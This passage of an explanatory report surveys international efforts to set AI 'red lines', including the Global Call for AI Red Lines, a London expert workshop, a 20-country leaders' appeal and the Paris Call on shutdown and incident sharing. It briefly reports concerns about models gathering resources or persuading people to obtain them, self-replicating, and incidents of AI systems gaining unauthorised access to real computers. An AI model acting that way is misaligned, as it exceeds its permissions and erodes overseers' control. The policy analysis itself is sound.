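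These averages are a rough guide. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, and about three-fifths of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also covered thresholds in general, not limits between rival states, and took place well before the incidents of 2026.

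The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including senior researchers from the United States and China, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai. But the text doesn't specify any red lines. Critics objected that this made it little more than a request for good regulation, and that people with incompatible ideas could all sign it. The organisers replied that the exact wording had to come out of negotiations. They also pointed out that aviation regulators set arbitrary numerical limits on risk, and that these work. The aviation comparison is fair when a regulator can ground an airline, but less so for two rivals with no authority above them to enforce a limit.

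The campaign's website does give examples, without endorsing them. Some would ban an act, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, while others would ban developing systems with a given capability, such as those "capable of" replicating themselves. By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the call demanded.

A workshop in London in December 2025 came closer to identifying specific acts. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the views of 76 experts from 16 countries. Some proposed barring advanced models from controlling the hardware they run on and from using large financial or cloud services, so that the models could not gather resources for themselves. Others doubted that this would work, because a capable model might persuade a person to obtain what it needs. Participants also thought that any universal limit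 on rapid gains in capability would first require coordination between the United States and China.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that they urged binding safety measures. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not define these thresholds, and the recent events they cited as reasons for concern were acts, including AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real computers. A capability threshold may still be suitable for convening states, because a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting, but it would be much less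 suitable for triggering sanctions.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised common methods for testing models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promised ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This excludes copies that other people have downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but it also aims to preserve the benefits of open weights and does not restrict their publication. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the Call contains no shared limits on risk and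 that CeSIA thought it was too weak.

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' appeal or the Paris Call, although Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call either. The United States and China did both endorse the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, in which the line is an act.
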